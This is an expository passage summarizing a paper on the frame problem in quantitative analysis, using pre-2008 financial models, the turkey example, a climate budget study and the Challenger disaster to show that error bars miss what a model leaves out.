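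*The frame problem in quantitative practice* mainly argues that an analysis's error bars don't account for what the analysis leaves out. The paper gives the example of financial models before 2008, which did not include the possibility that mortgages in many places would fail together. Another example is a turkey that grows more confident each morning that it will be fed, until it is killed the day before the holiday. Better calibration would not have helped the turkey, because every observation before that day agreed with its model.

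Ghirri and colleagues end their calculations in 2100, so a disaster in 2110 would not change the recommended budget, however much the government distrusted the models. They also acknowledge that their models may leave out tipping points, complex adaptation and structural changes in the economy.

A general category for unforeseen outcomes would need a guessed probability and payoff before analysts could use it in the formula, and the one-in-a-million example shows how strongly those guesses can affect the decision. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* concludes that no formal method can solve the problem, since any such method would need its own list of what to consider. It recommends practices that bring in other points of view, such as adversarial review, a wider range of scenarios and pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and try to explain why. Analysts can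 then add the outcomes these practices identify to their models, and the penalty rule can take them into account.

Identifying a danger isn't always enough to prevent it. The paper attributes the 1986 Challenger disaster to an analysis that gave too little prominence to the effect of cold on the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters. But engineers at the company that made the boosters had warned the evening before the launch that it would be too cold, and the managers who approved the launch overruled them.
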